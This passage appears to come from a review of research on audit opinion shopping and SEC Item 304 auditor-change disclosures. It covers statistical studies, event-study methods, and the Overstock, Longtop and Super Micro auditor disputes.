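Chen, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, used 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 to compare each company's chance of a modified opinion with and without a new audit partner. They found that companies succeeded in shopping between partners. Success was more likely if the client was important to the accounting firm's income, and less likely if the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. Companies that succeeded had lower-quality earnings.

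The researchers also checked the partners' records with other clients. Where a company's opinion improved after a change of partner, the new partner was more inclined to give clean opinions than the old one. This evidence is unusually direct because it covers how both partners treated other clients, not only what happened at the company itself.

The researchers chose China partly because they expected to find opinion shopping there. Investors had weak legal protection, auditors faced little risk of lawsuits, and audit firms had loose control over their partners. The result shows that this kind of shopping can work, but it may be less common in countries where a bad audit costs the audit firm more.

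Feng Chen, who worked on the Chinese study, also worked on the American study of companies that moved between offices of the same accounting firm. Chen and colleagues found that companies avoided going-concern opinions by changing offices, but their other findings were nearly the opposite of those in the Chinese study. From 2000 to 2017, successful shopping was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy. Successful shoppers tended to choose offices that seldom gave going-concern warnings to companies that went on to survive, and their later earnings were of higher quality than those of unsuccessful shoppers.

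This is what one would expect if the old office had been too cautious and the new one had better judgment, so the researchers judged most of these moves to be honest. Both offices issue reports under the firm's name and are subject to its internal reviews, so a company in real trouble may gain little by moving between offices. That might explain why Choi's team found harm where companies left the firm altogether.

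The comparison also means that getting a better opinion after changing auditors does not by itself show that anything went wrong. A regulator who assumed that every company that shopped successfully had cheated would penalise some whose previous auditors had been mistaken.

### Accounting estimates after a change of auditor

The SEC's definition of opinion shopping covers more than the wording of the audit report. A company that would get a clean opinion anyway may still want an auditor that will let it book a higher profit. DeFond, Zhang and Zhao (2018), in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, looked for this kind of shopping in accounting estimates, which companies must explain in a footnote when they change them.

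Suppose a company buys machines for $10 million. If it expects them to last five years, it charges $2 million a year against profit. If it decides at the outset that they will last ten years, it charges $1 million a year, and profit is $1 million a year higher for the first five years. An auditor would find it hard to prove either estimate wrong.

The researchers read the footnotes for up to three years before and after 1,809 auditor switches from 2004 to 2015. They picked out changes in estimates that raised profit and were at the managers' discretion. Companies made such changes in 2% of years before the switch and about 4.5% of years afterwards, when the amounts were also larger.

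Other changes in estimates served as a check. These either lowered profit, which auditors rarely resist, or resulted from something outside managers' control, such as a court settlement. They did not become more frequent after a change of auditor, as they should have if companies were just revising estimates more often in general.

Companies that made the profit-raising changes after switching were more likely to later restate their earnings downwards. One of them, Swisher Hygiene, cut its depreciation expense by $1.6 million in 2011 by assuming its assets would last longer. The SEC later charged it with fraudulent accounting in six other areas of its accounts for that year. DeFond and colleagues suspect that a convenient change in estimates is often a sign of wider manipulation.

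The profit-raising changes were more frequent at companies whose Item 4.01 filings reported a change of auditor in the last quarter of the year or a disagreement with the old auditor. This is evidence that the disclosures are informative. The researchers had less faith in disclosures about advice from the incoming auditor, because the company and its new auditor both have reasons to keep quiet about it, and the old auditor may not know enough to contradict them.

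DeFond's team could not tell whether the new auditors knew what they were allowing. Some may have gone along with the managers, and others may not yet have known the business well enough to object. Auditors in the second group would benefit from talking to their predecessors, so the disclosure Item 304 requires about whether the old auditor may speak freely could matter more to them than the public account of the dispute.

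The great majority of companies that changed auditors made no such change in their estimates. But changing estimates is only one of many ways to raise reported profit, and the study does not measure the others.

### How far to trust the estimates

Lennox's method estimates what would have happened to companies if they had made the opposite choice about changing auditors, using data from companies that did make that choice. This works if the two groups are alike except for the facts in the model, but companies that change auditors may differ in ways that no database records.

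For example, a company receives a going-concern opinion in March. In October it arranges a new loan that will keep it in business for years, and soon after it dismisses its auditor to save money. The new auditor gives a clean opinion because of the loan, and the old one would have done the same. If the model includes last year's opinion and debts but not the loan, the company appears to have shopped successfully for an opinion.

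Choi and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching each shopper with a company that was similar in measurable ways, and the results held. Matching corrects for differences that researchers can measure, but they can't measure the loan in the example. Lennox's check on the companies that gave reasons has the same limit.

The model can also understate how much a company gains by switching auditors. It predicts the opinion of a typical new auditor, but a company that is shopping picks a particular firm, perhaps one that has already indicated it will give the opinion the company wants. It is hard to say whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

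The later restatements and the Chinese partners' records are valuable because they do not come from the model's prediction of the opinion, although most of these studies still use the model to identify which companies count as shoppers. A company in undisclosed trouble might both change auditors and misstate its accounts, even if the new auditor was as strict as the old. Still, studies of different opinions, periods and countries have reached similar results, and hidden differences between companies are unlikely to explain all of them. The evidence that some companies shop successfully is therefore strong, though it gives only weak support to any particular percentage.

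### Shopping with Item 304 in force

The American studies from Lennox's onwards all use data from after the SEC tightened Item 304 in 1988. The opinion shopping found in these studies happened under the tightened rule, so the rule did not stop the practice. Without data from companies not subject to the rule, nobody can calculate how much it reduced opinion shopping.

Britain offers a rough comparison with the United States. When Lennox did his first study, British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange that they had changed auditors, and he expected the stricter American rules to make shopping less likely. He found shopping in both countries. But he did not estimate how much of any difference in shopping was due to disclosure. The countries also differed in their courts and accounting standards, and the samples contained different kinds of company.

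The method can't identify the companies that the rule deterred, either. If a company wanted to dismiss its auditor but didn't because it feared the filing, it would appear in the data as a company that kept its auditor even though *P*₀ was higher than *P*₁. So would a company that stayed because it liked the auditor or because a change was too much trouble.

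## What companies report about departing auditors, and how share prices respond

Item 4.01 filings contain few disagreements, though they should contain many if opinion shopping is as common as the statistical studies suggest. Researchers have counted these reports, compared them with what later happened to the companies, and measured how share prices moved when the reports appeared.

### How often companies report a disagreement

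In 1984 McConnell reported that 14% of auditor changes had followed a disagreement. Rietberg used the figure to argue that conflicts over accounting led to a fair number of changes.

The share in recent filings looks much smaller. Nwaeze (2024), in the preprint *Auditors’ Life Cycle in Clients and Auditor Independence*, used data from Audit Analytics, a firm that collects and classifies SEC filings. The starting totals add up to 23,291 auditor changes, of which Nwaeze kept 5,843 that followed a warning, such as a control weakness, an unfavourable opinion or a doubt about what managers had said. The company and its auditor had a confirmed disagreement in 657 of these, which is 11% of the changes with a warning but under 3% of all changes. The 3% is rough because the preprint gives two different periods for the data (1995 to 2022 and 2001 to 2020) and some of the starting totals seem to be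 in the wrong columns.

Lei and colleagues used the same database for 2003 to 2016 and got a very different result, counting disagreements in 1,761 of 9,568 auditor changes (18%). But one of the three database labels they relied on covers accounting issues in general, and 72% of the companies they counted had a material weakness in their internal controls. Most of these cases were probably reportable events, not disagreements.

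Much of the apparent fall from 14% to 3% may therefore come from the change of definition in 1988, when undisputed warnings became reportable events instead of disagreements. Adding reportable events back in brings the share to roughly the 18% that Lei and colleagues found, slightly above McConnell's figure. Internal control problems alone can account for much of that share. Of the 1,647 companies that changed auditors in 2004 up to early December, 152 (9%) disclosed internal control issues, according to the trade publication Compliance Week.

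Nwaeze's figures also differ by how the auditor left. Companies had a confirmed disagreement in 16% of resignations that followed a warning, 11% of ordinary dismissals, and only 7% of dismissals that followed a going-concern opinion. The last figure may seem surprisingly low, since a company with a going-concern opinion has an obvious motive to look for another auditor. Such companies may seldom dispute the warning, or they may be less willing to report a dispute.

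Disagreements were also more common early in the relationship, preceding 13% of the changes in an auditor's first four years and 7% of those after about ten years. Nwaeze concludes that auditors grow less independent the longer they stay. Another explanation is that companies and auditors who can't get along separate early, so the pairs that remain disagree less.

Counts of letters in which former auditors contradict the company's account are harder to find. McConnell's figure of 40% for clarifications by former auditors uses data that end in 1978, before the rules on reportable events and the present deadlines were introduced. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes Database* covers about 16 changes a week and records whether each former auditor agreed with the company's disclosure, so a researcher could use it to repeat McConnell's count for every year since 2000.

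### Disputes that end without a filing

Disputes seem to be an ordinary part of an auditor's job. Nwaeze notes that companies and auditors disagree frequently and often resolve their disagreements without any change in their relationship, which matches what auditors recalled in the 2014 field study.

Auditors concede some points. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) used auditors' own reports of how they handled managers' attempts to manage earnings. Lei and colleagues cite their work for the finding that auditors are more likely to compromise when the accounting standard is imprecise. Imprecise standards also leave the most room for a second firm to take a different view, so auditors are most likely to compromise in the disputes that are most likely to tempt a company to shop for an opinion.

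Companies also describe more friction when asked directly than they do in their filings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, surveyed companies about why they had changed auditors. In GAO's *Q8. Which of the following reasons explain why you changed auditors?*, an estimated 40% (plus or minus about eight percentage points) said they had wanted a better working relationship. The figure was 67% among large companies. A better relationship may just mean a more responsive partner, so these answers don't show how many companies had accounting disputes. But they suggest that many companies whose filings report no disagreement had been unhappy with their auditor.

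The survey and the filings match more closely on who ended the relationship. In the GAO survey, 22% of companies said that their auditor had resigned or declined reappointment. Compliance Week reported an Audit Analytics finding that resignations made up 18% to 34% of auditor changes in the four years to 2004. A company can't easily misdescribe a resignation, because the auditor knows whether it resigned, but it has much more discretion in deciding whether an argument amounted to a disagreement.

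### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

A low rate of reported disagreements may only mean that many companies change auditors for other reasons. More than 6,500 companies changed auditors between 2002 and early 2007, and Compliance Week attributed many of the early changes to the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor whether or not they had disagreed with it.

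The same rate of reported disagreements can result from very different behaviour, even if the number of ordinary auditor changes is fixed. Suppose that in one year 200 companies have a serious dispute with their auditor and 800 others change auditors for unrelated reasons. If half of the disputes end in a change and every company reports honestly, 100 of 900 filings (11%) contain a disagreement. The table gives three ways the rate could fall to 3%.

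| What happens | Changes that follow a dispute | Disagreements reported | Reported rate | Effect on the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence: more companies accept their auditor's treatment | 25 | 25 | 25 of 825 | More companies use the treatment the auditor wanted |
| Settlement in the company's favour: more auditors give way | 25 | 25 | 25 of 825 | More companies use the treatment the auditor opposed |
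| Concealment: companies and former auditors keep quiet | 100 | 27 | 27 of 900 | The new auditor may allow the disputed treatment, and investors aren't told |

The SEC wanted the first outcome, and the other two are failures of the rule. Researchers cannot tell the three apart by counting filings, but they can look for concealment by checking whether trouble later emerged at companies that had reported none.

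Former auditors can keep quiet about a disagreement without being dishonest. The SEC suggested in 1985 that some accountants rationalise the loss of a client to avoid ill will. An auditor may persuade itself that the company left over the fee, and Rietberg thought disagreements might go unreported for this reason.

### Stock phrases and missing reasons

Most companies disclose little beyond the required statements. *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?* concluded that companies use boilerplate and treat Item 304 as a checklist. Several of the changes it examined followed going-concern doubts or serious control problems, which often led to restatements, yet many companies were not fully forthright about them. The study also concluded that neither companies nor auditors seem to take the rule seriously, but that is a judgment about motive, which wording alone can't prove.

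Few companies volunteer a reason for changing auditors. Glass Lewis, a research firm that advises large investors, found that companies gave no reason for nearly three-quarters of the changes in 2005, according to Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. Its report for 2006 covered 1,322 companies and found no explanation in more than 1,000 cases, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Tell the Public Why the Auditor Split* (2007). Grant Thornton, a large accounting firm, urged the SEC to require companies to explain every change.

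*Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction* found that managers were less likely to explain an auditor change that followed red flags. An investor might therefore treat a missing reason as a warning, but it would be a weak one. If three-quarters of companies give no reason, then even if they include every troubled company, their chance of trouble is only a third higher than the average for all companies, for example 16% instead of 12%.

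The SEC regularly writes to companies with questions about their filings, and it can sometimes find out this way why an auditor left. In 2010 it asked Blue Wave Group why it had dismissed its auditor. The company replied that the auditor had misled it about its expertise and lacked the necessary work ethic, and that its main contact there was still a student. It said it had kept the auditor longer than it wished because its annual report was due. Roddel (2021), in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*, presents this exchange as a model for how the SEC might get fuller explanations. The reply is more informative than the usual filing, but it gives only the company's side of the dispute.

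### What the date of a dismissal reveals

Roddel's article describes a study in which Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens tested whether the disclosures help predict later restatements of a company's accounts. Across about 1,400 auditor dismissals, companies that had disclosed a disagreement or another auditor concern were no more likely to restate than the rest.

The date of the dismissal was a better guide to later restatements. Companies almost always engage their auditor early in the fiscal year, so a company that dismisses its auditor after the second quarter has usually changed its mind within months. Dismissals in the third or fourth quarter, or during the audit work after year-end, were roughly 40% more likely to be followed by a restatement than earlier dismissals. If 10% of the companies that dismissed their auditors early later restated, for example, about 14% of those that dismissed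 them late would.

According to the abstract, which Marsh reproduces in *Burks Paper Accepted by JAPP*, material weaknesses and delistings (removal of a company's shares from an exchange) also generally became more likely the later in the year a company dismissed its auditor. The pattern persisted after Burks and Stevens accounted for everything negative the companies had disclosed. They attribute it to growing conflicts that the companies kept out of their filings.

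A late change also gives the new auditor less time, which could cause mistakes. Earlier researchers had preferred this explanation, but Burks and Stevens's analyses pointed to hidden conflict instead. A new auditor may also find old errors because it has no stake in earlier judgments. That alone cannot explain the difference between late and early changes, since companies that dismiss an auditor early also get a new one.

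Companies were no more likely to disclose disputes when they dismissed an auditor late than when they did so early. If late dismissals follow disputes more often, as the restatements suggest, some companies must be leaving those disputes out. This is the best evidence of concealment in these studies, but it is indirect. A company in financial trouble could lose patience with its auditor and also misstate its accounts without ever having argued with the auditor.

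Roddel's word "useless" is slightly too strong for the data. At Nwaeze's rate of 3%, a sample of 1,400 dismissals would contain about 42 disagreements. If 10% of companies normally restate, about four restatements would be expected among them, and six could easily be chance. Burks and Stevens also counted other auditor concerns, which are more common, so their test had more cases than this. Burks blamed the result partly on how uncommon and inconsistent the disclosures are. The failure is mainly that thousands of filings report nothing. A disagreement that is disclosed may still be informative, as DeFond's team found when they looked at changes in accounting estimates.

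*Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* used a different timing rule to classify auditor changes from 2003 to 2014. It called a change planned if it came after the audit report but before the shareholders' meeting, and abrupt if it came at any other time. Abrupt changes were more strongly linked to signs of risk at the company and were more likely to be resignations. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* explains why a resignation near the end of an audit is so worrying. The auditor has already done most of the work by then, and would normally resign only over a risk that it could not manage by other means.

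Companies that change auditors near fiscal year-end seldom disclose a disagreement. In *When do Companies Change Auditor?*, Audit Analytics found 18 changes within 30 days of year-end in one set of filings, and described two as unusual because the companies disclosed a disagreement.

### How an event study works

Filings that predict little could still give investors some news. An event study tests this by asking whether the company's share price moved more than the market can explain around the day of the disclosure. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with the market, and then calculates

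*abnormal return* = *R* − (*a* + *bM*)

Here *R* is the share's return on the day and *M* is the market's return. The figures *a* and *b* come from an earlier period. If a share with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5 falls by 5% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its expected return is −1.5% and its abnormal return is −3.5%. Researchers add up each share's abnormal returns over several days and average the totals across companies.

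Researchers can confidently rule out chance only if the average abnormal return is large compared with its standard error, which is the spread of the individual returns divided by the square root of the number of companies. If abnormal returns over three days typically vary by 8 points, 25 disagreements give a standard error of 1.6 points, so the average fall must exceed about 3.2%. With 400 disagreements, a fall of 0.8% would be enough. If 16 companies change auditors each week and 3% of them report a disagreement, a full year of filings contains only about 25 disagreements.

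A longer window captures news that leaks early, but also more unrelated news. Over 90 days the same shares would vary by about 44 points, so even a sample of 400 companies would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

### Price reactions to disagreements and warnings

Fried and Schiff (1981) tested the rules of the 1970s by comparing companies that changed auditors with similar companies that did not. Share prices reacted negatively around the time of the change, though the reason was unclear. The results for disagreements did not support the SEC's requirement that companies list and describe them. Investors seemed to treat the change itself as bad news, so a company that parted with its auditor on good terms would have suffered too.

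*A market test of investor reaction to disagreements* (Smith and Nichols, 1982) examined the disagreements directly. Lei and colleagues list it among four studies that found a significantly negative reaction around the announcement of an auditor change or disagreement. The conflict with Fried and Schiff may be less serious than it seems, because few companies disclosed a disagreement and a study could easily miss a real effect.

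*The determinants of the market reaction to an announcement of a change* examined what explained the size of the share price reaction to auditor changes at companies on the New York and American stock exchanges from 1980 to 1986. An earlier qualified opinion or a disclosed disagreement helped explain it, as did changes in the company's debt and in the largest shareholder's stake. The difference in quality between the old and new auditors did not. This is consistent with investors caring more about signs of conflict than about the new auditor's reputation. But the study treated a qualified opinion and a disagreement as one factor, so the disagreement may have added nothing to what investors already knew from the opinion.

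After 1988 researchers could also study reportable events. In *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events*, Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan (2003) examined whether disclosing these events gave investors new information. Doubts about whether the accounts are reliable should matter more to shareholders than weak controls, which make errors possible but do not mean that any have occurred. Lei and colleagues cite this study as finding that the market reacts negatively to auditor resignations.

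*How do investors react to auditor resignations?* (2019) found that investors reacted negatively to reportable events in the years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The study of voluntary reasons also found a negative reaction to auditor changes that followed red flags, beyond any effect of the reportable events or the auditor's resignation. Investors were evidently combining information from several sources, including the Item 4.01 filing.

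New auditors, who can question the old firm directly, also seem to take the disclosures seriously. Lei and colleagues found that they charge about 25% more when a company has had a disagreement in the broad sense, after allowing for the company's size and financial condition. An accounting firm can lose money if it misjudges a client's risk, so its fees are a useful check on the share-price evidence.

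### Resignations and welcome dismissals

Investors have good reason to take a resignation more seriously than a dismissal. An auditor that resigns gives up its fees, which it would rarely do unless it thought the client was a serious risk. A company can dismiss its auditor for many reasons, from a dispute to a cheaper offer from another firm.

Earlier studies used short windows and got mixed results. *How do investors react to auditor resignations?* used a longer window and found that prices began to fall 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days afterwards. Under today's filing deadline of four business days, most of the decline before the announcement would also come before the resignation, so the filing can't have caused it. Investors were probably already learning about the troubles that later drove the auditor away. The continued fall might mean that they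 were slow to absorb the announcement, or that more bad news followed.

Share prices sometimes rise when a company dismisses its auditor. *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* studied companies that had restated their accounts to correct errors. When such a company dismissed its auditor and hired one of similar size, its share price rose by 5.9% if the restatement had been severe and by 0.6% if it had been milder, a statistically significant difference. Investors apparently thought that the company was restoring its credibility, since the old auditor had approved the faulty accounts.

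An average across all dismissals can therefore be misleading. If 40 dismissals raise share prices by 6% and 60 others lower them by 4%, the average reaction is zero, even though investors learned something from every filing. The same problem arises if, as Ha argues, some switches signal managers' confidence, so researchers have to separate companies by financial condition and previous audit opinion.

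### What a price drop can't measure

A company may announce in a single filing that its auditor has left, that the auditor's last report contained a going-concern paragraph, that the two sides disagreed, and that a smaller firm has taken over. If the share price falls by 6% that day, nobody can tell from that one case how much of the fall is due to each item. Researchers can separate the effects by comparing many filings, but only if the items often appear apart, which they seldom do. In Lei and colleagues' matched sample, the correlation between disagreements and reportable events was 0.80, where 1 would mean that they always occurred together.

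The price drop is also a poor measure of the penalty that might deter a company, the *D* in the earlier model, because it includes the effect of bad news that investors would have learned anyway. If a disagreement reveals a loss that the company would have had to report three months later, the filing has brought the fall forward. A manager deciding whether to change auditors would count only the harm from the earlier timing and any extra suspicion, so in this respect the observed drop overstates *D*.

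The average price drop in event studies may also understate how strongly investors react to disagreements, because these studies cover only companies that changed auditors. Companies that expected the worst reaction had the strongest reason to keep their auditors, and those that did so filed nothing. If the rule deterred every company facing a large drop, the remaining filings would show small price reactions, and a researcher might conclude that investors did not care. A large average drop would show that the news reached investors, but it would come entirely from companies that the rule had failed to deter.

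## Disputes that reached the public record

In three disputes since 2009, an auditor put its objections to a client in writing and the client made them public. Overstock.com dismissed Grant Thornton in 2009 after an argument over $785,000. Deloitte resigned from Longtop Financial Technologies in 2011 after banks told it that Longtop's cash balances were false. Ernst & Young resigned from Super Micro Computer in 2024 because it no longer trusted what managers and directors told it.

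### Overstock and the $785,000 refund

Overstock, an internet retailer, sold many of its goods through other merchants, which it called fulfilment partners. It overpaid one of them by about $785,000, mostly during 2008. The partner reported the error at the end of January 2009, and by late March Overstock had recovered the money by paying less for the partner's goods. It recorded the whole benefit in the first quarter of 2009.

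The dispute was about whether Overstock's $785,000 refund belonged in 2008 or 2009. If Overstock already had a right to the refund at the end of 2008, it had an asset then, so its 2008 loss should have been $785,000 smaller and the refund should have added nothing to its 2009 results. The total over the two years is the same either way, but moving the refund to 2008 would have raised Overstock's net loss for the first nine months of 2009 from about $2.5 million to about $3.3 million.

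Overstock argued that it had no asset at the end of 2008 because it could not count on getting the money back. The partner had tied repayment to a separate claim for sales taxes, and Overstock did not want to spoil the relationship by enforcing its contract. It had consulted PwC, then its auditor, before choosing this treatment. But the contract allowed Overstock to deduct what it was owed from later payments, and the partner had itself raised the overpayment before Overstock filed its 2008 annual report. The case for recording an asset in 2008 looks stronger on these facts, but two competent firms could disagree about it.

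Overstock replaced PwC with Grant Thornton in March 2009. In its filing, which CapEdge reproduces, Overstock stated that it had received no advice from Grant Thornton that mattered to its accounting decisions. Nothing suggests that Overstock chose the firm for its views.

On November 3, SEC staff reviewing Overstock's reports asked in a letter why the company had not recorded the overpayment as an asset in 2008. Overstock maintained that Grant Thornton asked for a restatement only after the letter arrived, according to RTTNews. Grant Thornton would not sign off on the third-quarter accounts, and the audit committee dismissed the firm. Overstock then filed its quarterly report without an auditor's review. Patrick Byrne, the chairman and chief executive, announced this in a press release, Accounting Today reported.

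Overstock's Form 8-K was dated November 16. Four days later, Grant Thornton (2009) wrote to the SEC that it did not agree with the company's statements about the firm. Byrne's point-by-point reply to the letter appears in *Patrick Byrne*, a post on the accounting news site Going Concern.

| Subject | Overstock's account | Grant Thornton's account |
|---|---|---|
| The 2008 accounts | Grant Thornton advised the company to restate them. | It had not audited any of Overstock's accounts and took no position on 2008. |
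| The audit report for 2009 | The company had to describe what Grant Thornton would have objected to in that report. | It had not performed an audit, so the reference to a report was incorrect. |
| The 2009 quarterly accounts | Grant Thornton "revised its earlier position" after consulting within the firm. | Overstock brought up the overpayment in October. After looking into it, Grant Thornton concluded that the company's treatment was wrong. |
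| The third-quarter review | Grant Thornton had reported on October 30 that the review was finished. | The review was incomplete when Overstock dismissed it. |

Byrne had a fair answer on the second point. Item 304's test is hypothetical, so a company may have to describe a report that nobody has written.

The last two points are harder to settle. Byrne quoted an October report in which Grant Thornton told the audit committee that it had finished its review and found only "immaterial differences", which he put at a net $35,000 over nine months. If he quoted it fairly, the firm had been ready to accept the accounts and changed its mind within days, at about the time the SEC's letter arrived. Grant Thornton did not mention the report in its own letter. Its later view may well have been right, though, if the SEC had raised a good question.

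Grant Thornton's letter confirmed that the firm had advised Overstock to tell investors to stop relying on its accounts for the first two quarters of 2009 because they needed material changes. The firm added that other items, which Overstock had listed in its filing, were still unresolved and could also have a material effect. This was the most useful part of the letter for investors, who might have thought from Byrne's account alone that the dispute was only about a single refund.

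Overstock later hired KPMG to audit its 2009 financial statements and review each of that year's first three quarters, according to RTTNews' *Overstock.com Engages KPMG As Auditor*, so a third firm had to examine the quarters in dispute. Accounting Today noted that Overstock continued to cite PwC's opinion against Grant Thornton's.

Overstock dismissed its auditor even though it had to disclose the dispute. Patrick Byrne, the company's chief executive, seems to have treated the publicity as a chance to argue his case. Disclosure is a weaker deterrent for a chief executive who believes he is right and enjoys a fight than for one who fears embarrassment.

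### Longtop and the false bank confirmations

Longtop sold software to Chinese banks, and its shares had traded in New York since October 2007. Deloitte's Chinese firm had given it six clean opinions in a row, according to RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* (2011). As a foreign company, Longtop filed its annual reports on Form 20-F and announced other news on Form 6-K. It had to report a change of auditor in its next annual report, rather than within the four days allowed by Form 8-K, and to ask the departing auditor for a letter to the SEC to file with that report.

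An auditor checks a company's cash by asking its banks to confirm the balances. On April 2, 2011, Deloitte reported in a draft that it had confirmed between 85% and 93% of Longtop's stated balances. Later that month Citron Research, which published stock commentary online, called Longtop a complete fraud. Longtop denied this on a call with investors two days later.

In May, Deloitte went back to Longtop's banks, this time apparently approaching their headquarters instead of the local branches that had confirmed the balances before. Deloitte described the result in its resignation letter, which appears in full in Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff*. Bank employees said that they had no record of some transactions and that earlier confirmations were false. Deposits differed from the figures on Longtop's books, and the banks had made large loans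 to Longtop that were missing from those books.

Deloitte began a second round of bank confirmations on May 17. Longtop officials, including the chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. The company telephoned banks and claimed that Deloitte was not its auditor. Its staff seized confirmation documents at the banks, threatened to keep the auditors from leaving Longtop's offices unless they left their files behind, and then took some of the auditors' working papers. On May 20, Longtop's chairman told a Deloitte partner that there was fake cash on the books because there had been fake revenue. When asked who was involved, he answered "senior management".

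Deloitte resigned on May 22, citing the false records, the interference with its audit and the detention of its files. In its resignation letter, it wrote that investors should no longer rely on its earlier audit reports, and it reminded the board of its duty under Section 10A to notify the SEC of illegal acts. Deloitte addressed the letter to Longtop's audit committee but agreed that the SEC and the next auditor could receive copies. Longtop attached the letter to a Form 6-K the next day, according to the SEC's *Application for Order to Show Cause*, a September 2011 court filing.

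Most of what Deloitte described matched the reportable events in Item 304, since it could no longer rely on managers and had found information that undermined past accounts. There was no dispute over accounting principles. Deloitte had a reputation to protect with 44 other clients registered with the SEC, which in DeAngelo's theory gives an auditor more reason to speak out.

Investors could not sell when they read the letter because the New York Stock Exchange had already halted trading in Longtop's shares, on May 17 according to the SEC. At the last price, $18.93, the company was worth about $1.08 billion. Because there were no trades, an event study of the days around May 23 would find no price reaction to one of the most damaging letters an auditor has made public. The exchange delisted the shares on August 29.

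The best estimate of the size of the fraud comes from *Faris et al v. Longtop Financial Technologies Limited et al* (Scheindlin, 2014), a judge's opinion in a lawsuit by investors. The judge drew on notes that Derek Palaschuk, the chief financial officer, typed after a phone call with the chief executive in May 2011. According to the notes, the chief executive said Longtop had been a fraud since 2004 and had never really made a profit. By his account, it had $131 million in cash, not the $421 million on its balance sheet, and about 40% of its revenue for the latest fiscal year was not real. These figures come from one man's record of a conversation, not from an audit.

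The usual ways of correcting accounts then failed. Finextra's *Auditors exit and CFO quits as SEC probes Longtop* reported that the audit committee had hired American lawyers and authorised the hiring of forensic accountants. But the committee's chairman and two members resigned effective July 1, according to Longtop (2011). The company never filed its annual report for the year to March 2011, which should have formally reported Deloitte's departure. The SEC cancelled the company's registration that December.

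The SEC could not easily check Deloitte's claims either. It subpoenaed the firm's audit papers on May 27, but in July Deloitte refused to produce them, arguing that Chinese law prohibited it. The SEC went to court and received the papers only after asking China's securities regulator for help in August 2012. It moved to drop the court case in January 2014 (SEC, 2014). So for more than a year after Deloitte resigned, the public letter was the fullest account of its findings that the SEC had from the firm.

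Investors won a judgment of $882.3 million against Longtop and its former chief executive in November 2013, but neither had appeared in court. The D&O Diary (2013), a blog on corporate liability, noted that the investors still had to collect the money. A jury later found Palaschuk liable too and assigned him 1% of the responsibility, according to PR Newswire. The court had already dismissed the claim against Deloitte in April 2013. Orrick, a law firm, explains that the investors had not adequately alleged that Deloitte made false statements or had the state of mind that securities fraud requires.

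### Super Micro and EY

Super Micro, a Californian server maker, had a history of accounting problems. Several employees resigned after its audit committee investigated sales and revenue recognition in 2017. In 2020 the company paid $17.5 million to settle an SEC investigation, without admitting or denying the allegations, according to Capital Brief. EY replaced Deloitte as its auditor, and EY's first audit was for the fiscal year ending June 30, 2024, according to TipRanks.

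EY did not finish that audit. In late July 2024 it told the audit committee that it was worried about governance, internal controls and whether the company was giving it complete information. It also warned that the annual report might be late. TipRanks' *Supermicro plunges after Ernst & Young resigns as registered public accountant* quotes this part of the company's filing. The board set up a special committee to investigate EY's concerns.

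EY resigned on Thursday, October 24, and Super Micro filed its report on Wednesday, October 30, the last day the rule allowed. In its resignation letter, EY wrote that it could no longer rely on "management's and the Audit Committee's representations" and was unwilling to be associated with the financial statements. This closely follows the wording of the second kind of reportable event in Item 304, but also includes the audit committee, which is supposed to protect an auditor from managers. EY had also questioned whether the company was committed to integrity and whether the board could act independently of the chief executive, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*.

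In the same filing, Super Micro said that it disagreed with EY's decision to resign, noting that the special committee had not finished its work, and that it expected no restatement. Its shares fell by 33% that day. EY's stated reason concerned whom it could trust rather than a particular transaction, so investors had no figure like Overstock's $785,000 from which to judge how much reported profit was in doubt.

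The special committee announced its findings on December 2, in a press release that Super Micro filed with the SEC. The committee's only member was Susie Giordano, a director who had joined the board in August to lead the investigation. Lawyers from Cooley and forensic accountants from another firm worked for her. They interviewed 68 people and examined 52 sales, including two that EY had singled out. They did not disagree with how the company had recorded any of the sales. The committee found no substantial reason to doubt the integrity of senior managers or the audit committee, and concluded that the facts did not support EY's resignation.

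The committee also considered nine people who had resigned after the 2017 investigation and later returned as employees or contractors. It judged the decisions to rehire them "the product of reasonable business judgment" (Fortune, 2024), but found that Super Micro had not always told the audit committee or the auditor promptly. In June 2024 the company did not tell EY before making a consulting agreement with its former chief financial officer, who had resigned after the investigation.

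That was about a month before EY complained that it was not getting complete information, so the committee's findings support part of EY's complaint. The committee still rejected the conclusion EY drew from it, which is consistent because a company's accounts can be accurate even when it has withheld information its auditor needed.

It is hard to decide which side to believe on the larger question of integrity. The committee spent far more time and reviewed far more documents than an auditor normally would on such a matter. But the board had chosen the committee's only member, and EY doubted the board's independence. EY heard the committee's interim findings on October 2 and resigned three weeks later, so the findings had evidently not reassured it. EY did not have to prove anything to resign, though, and an auditor can lose trust in a client without finding any wrong figures.

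Super Micro's shares rose about 29% on the day of the announcement, according to NBC New York. The company had hired BDO as its new auditor on November 18 (Supermicro, 2024), but BDO had not yet certified any of the company's accounts. In both October and December, investors reacted strongly to one side's account of a dispute before they had an audited figure to check it against.

The resignation also hurt Super Micro in other ways. Its annual report had been due on August 29, 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the company caught up with its late reports in February 2025 and blamed the delay on EY's concerns and resignation, and the investigation cost $18.6 million. A late report can also breach an exchange's listing rules and trigger a default on a company's loans, according to a legal guide to auditor changes from Thomson Reuters (2015). Careful wording in an Item 4.01 filing does not reduce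 this harm, so an auditor's threat to resign in the middle of an audit may restrain managers more than the prospect of disclosure does.

The dispute gained new significance in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people associated with Super Micro over alleged breaches of export controls. The company was not a defendant, and Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*, described it as a victim of schemes that had deceived its compliance team. A director also resigned.

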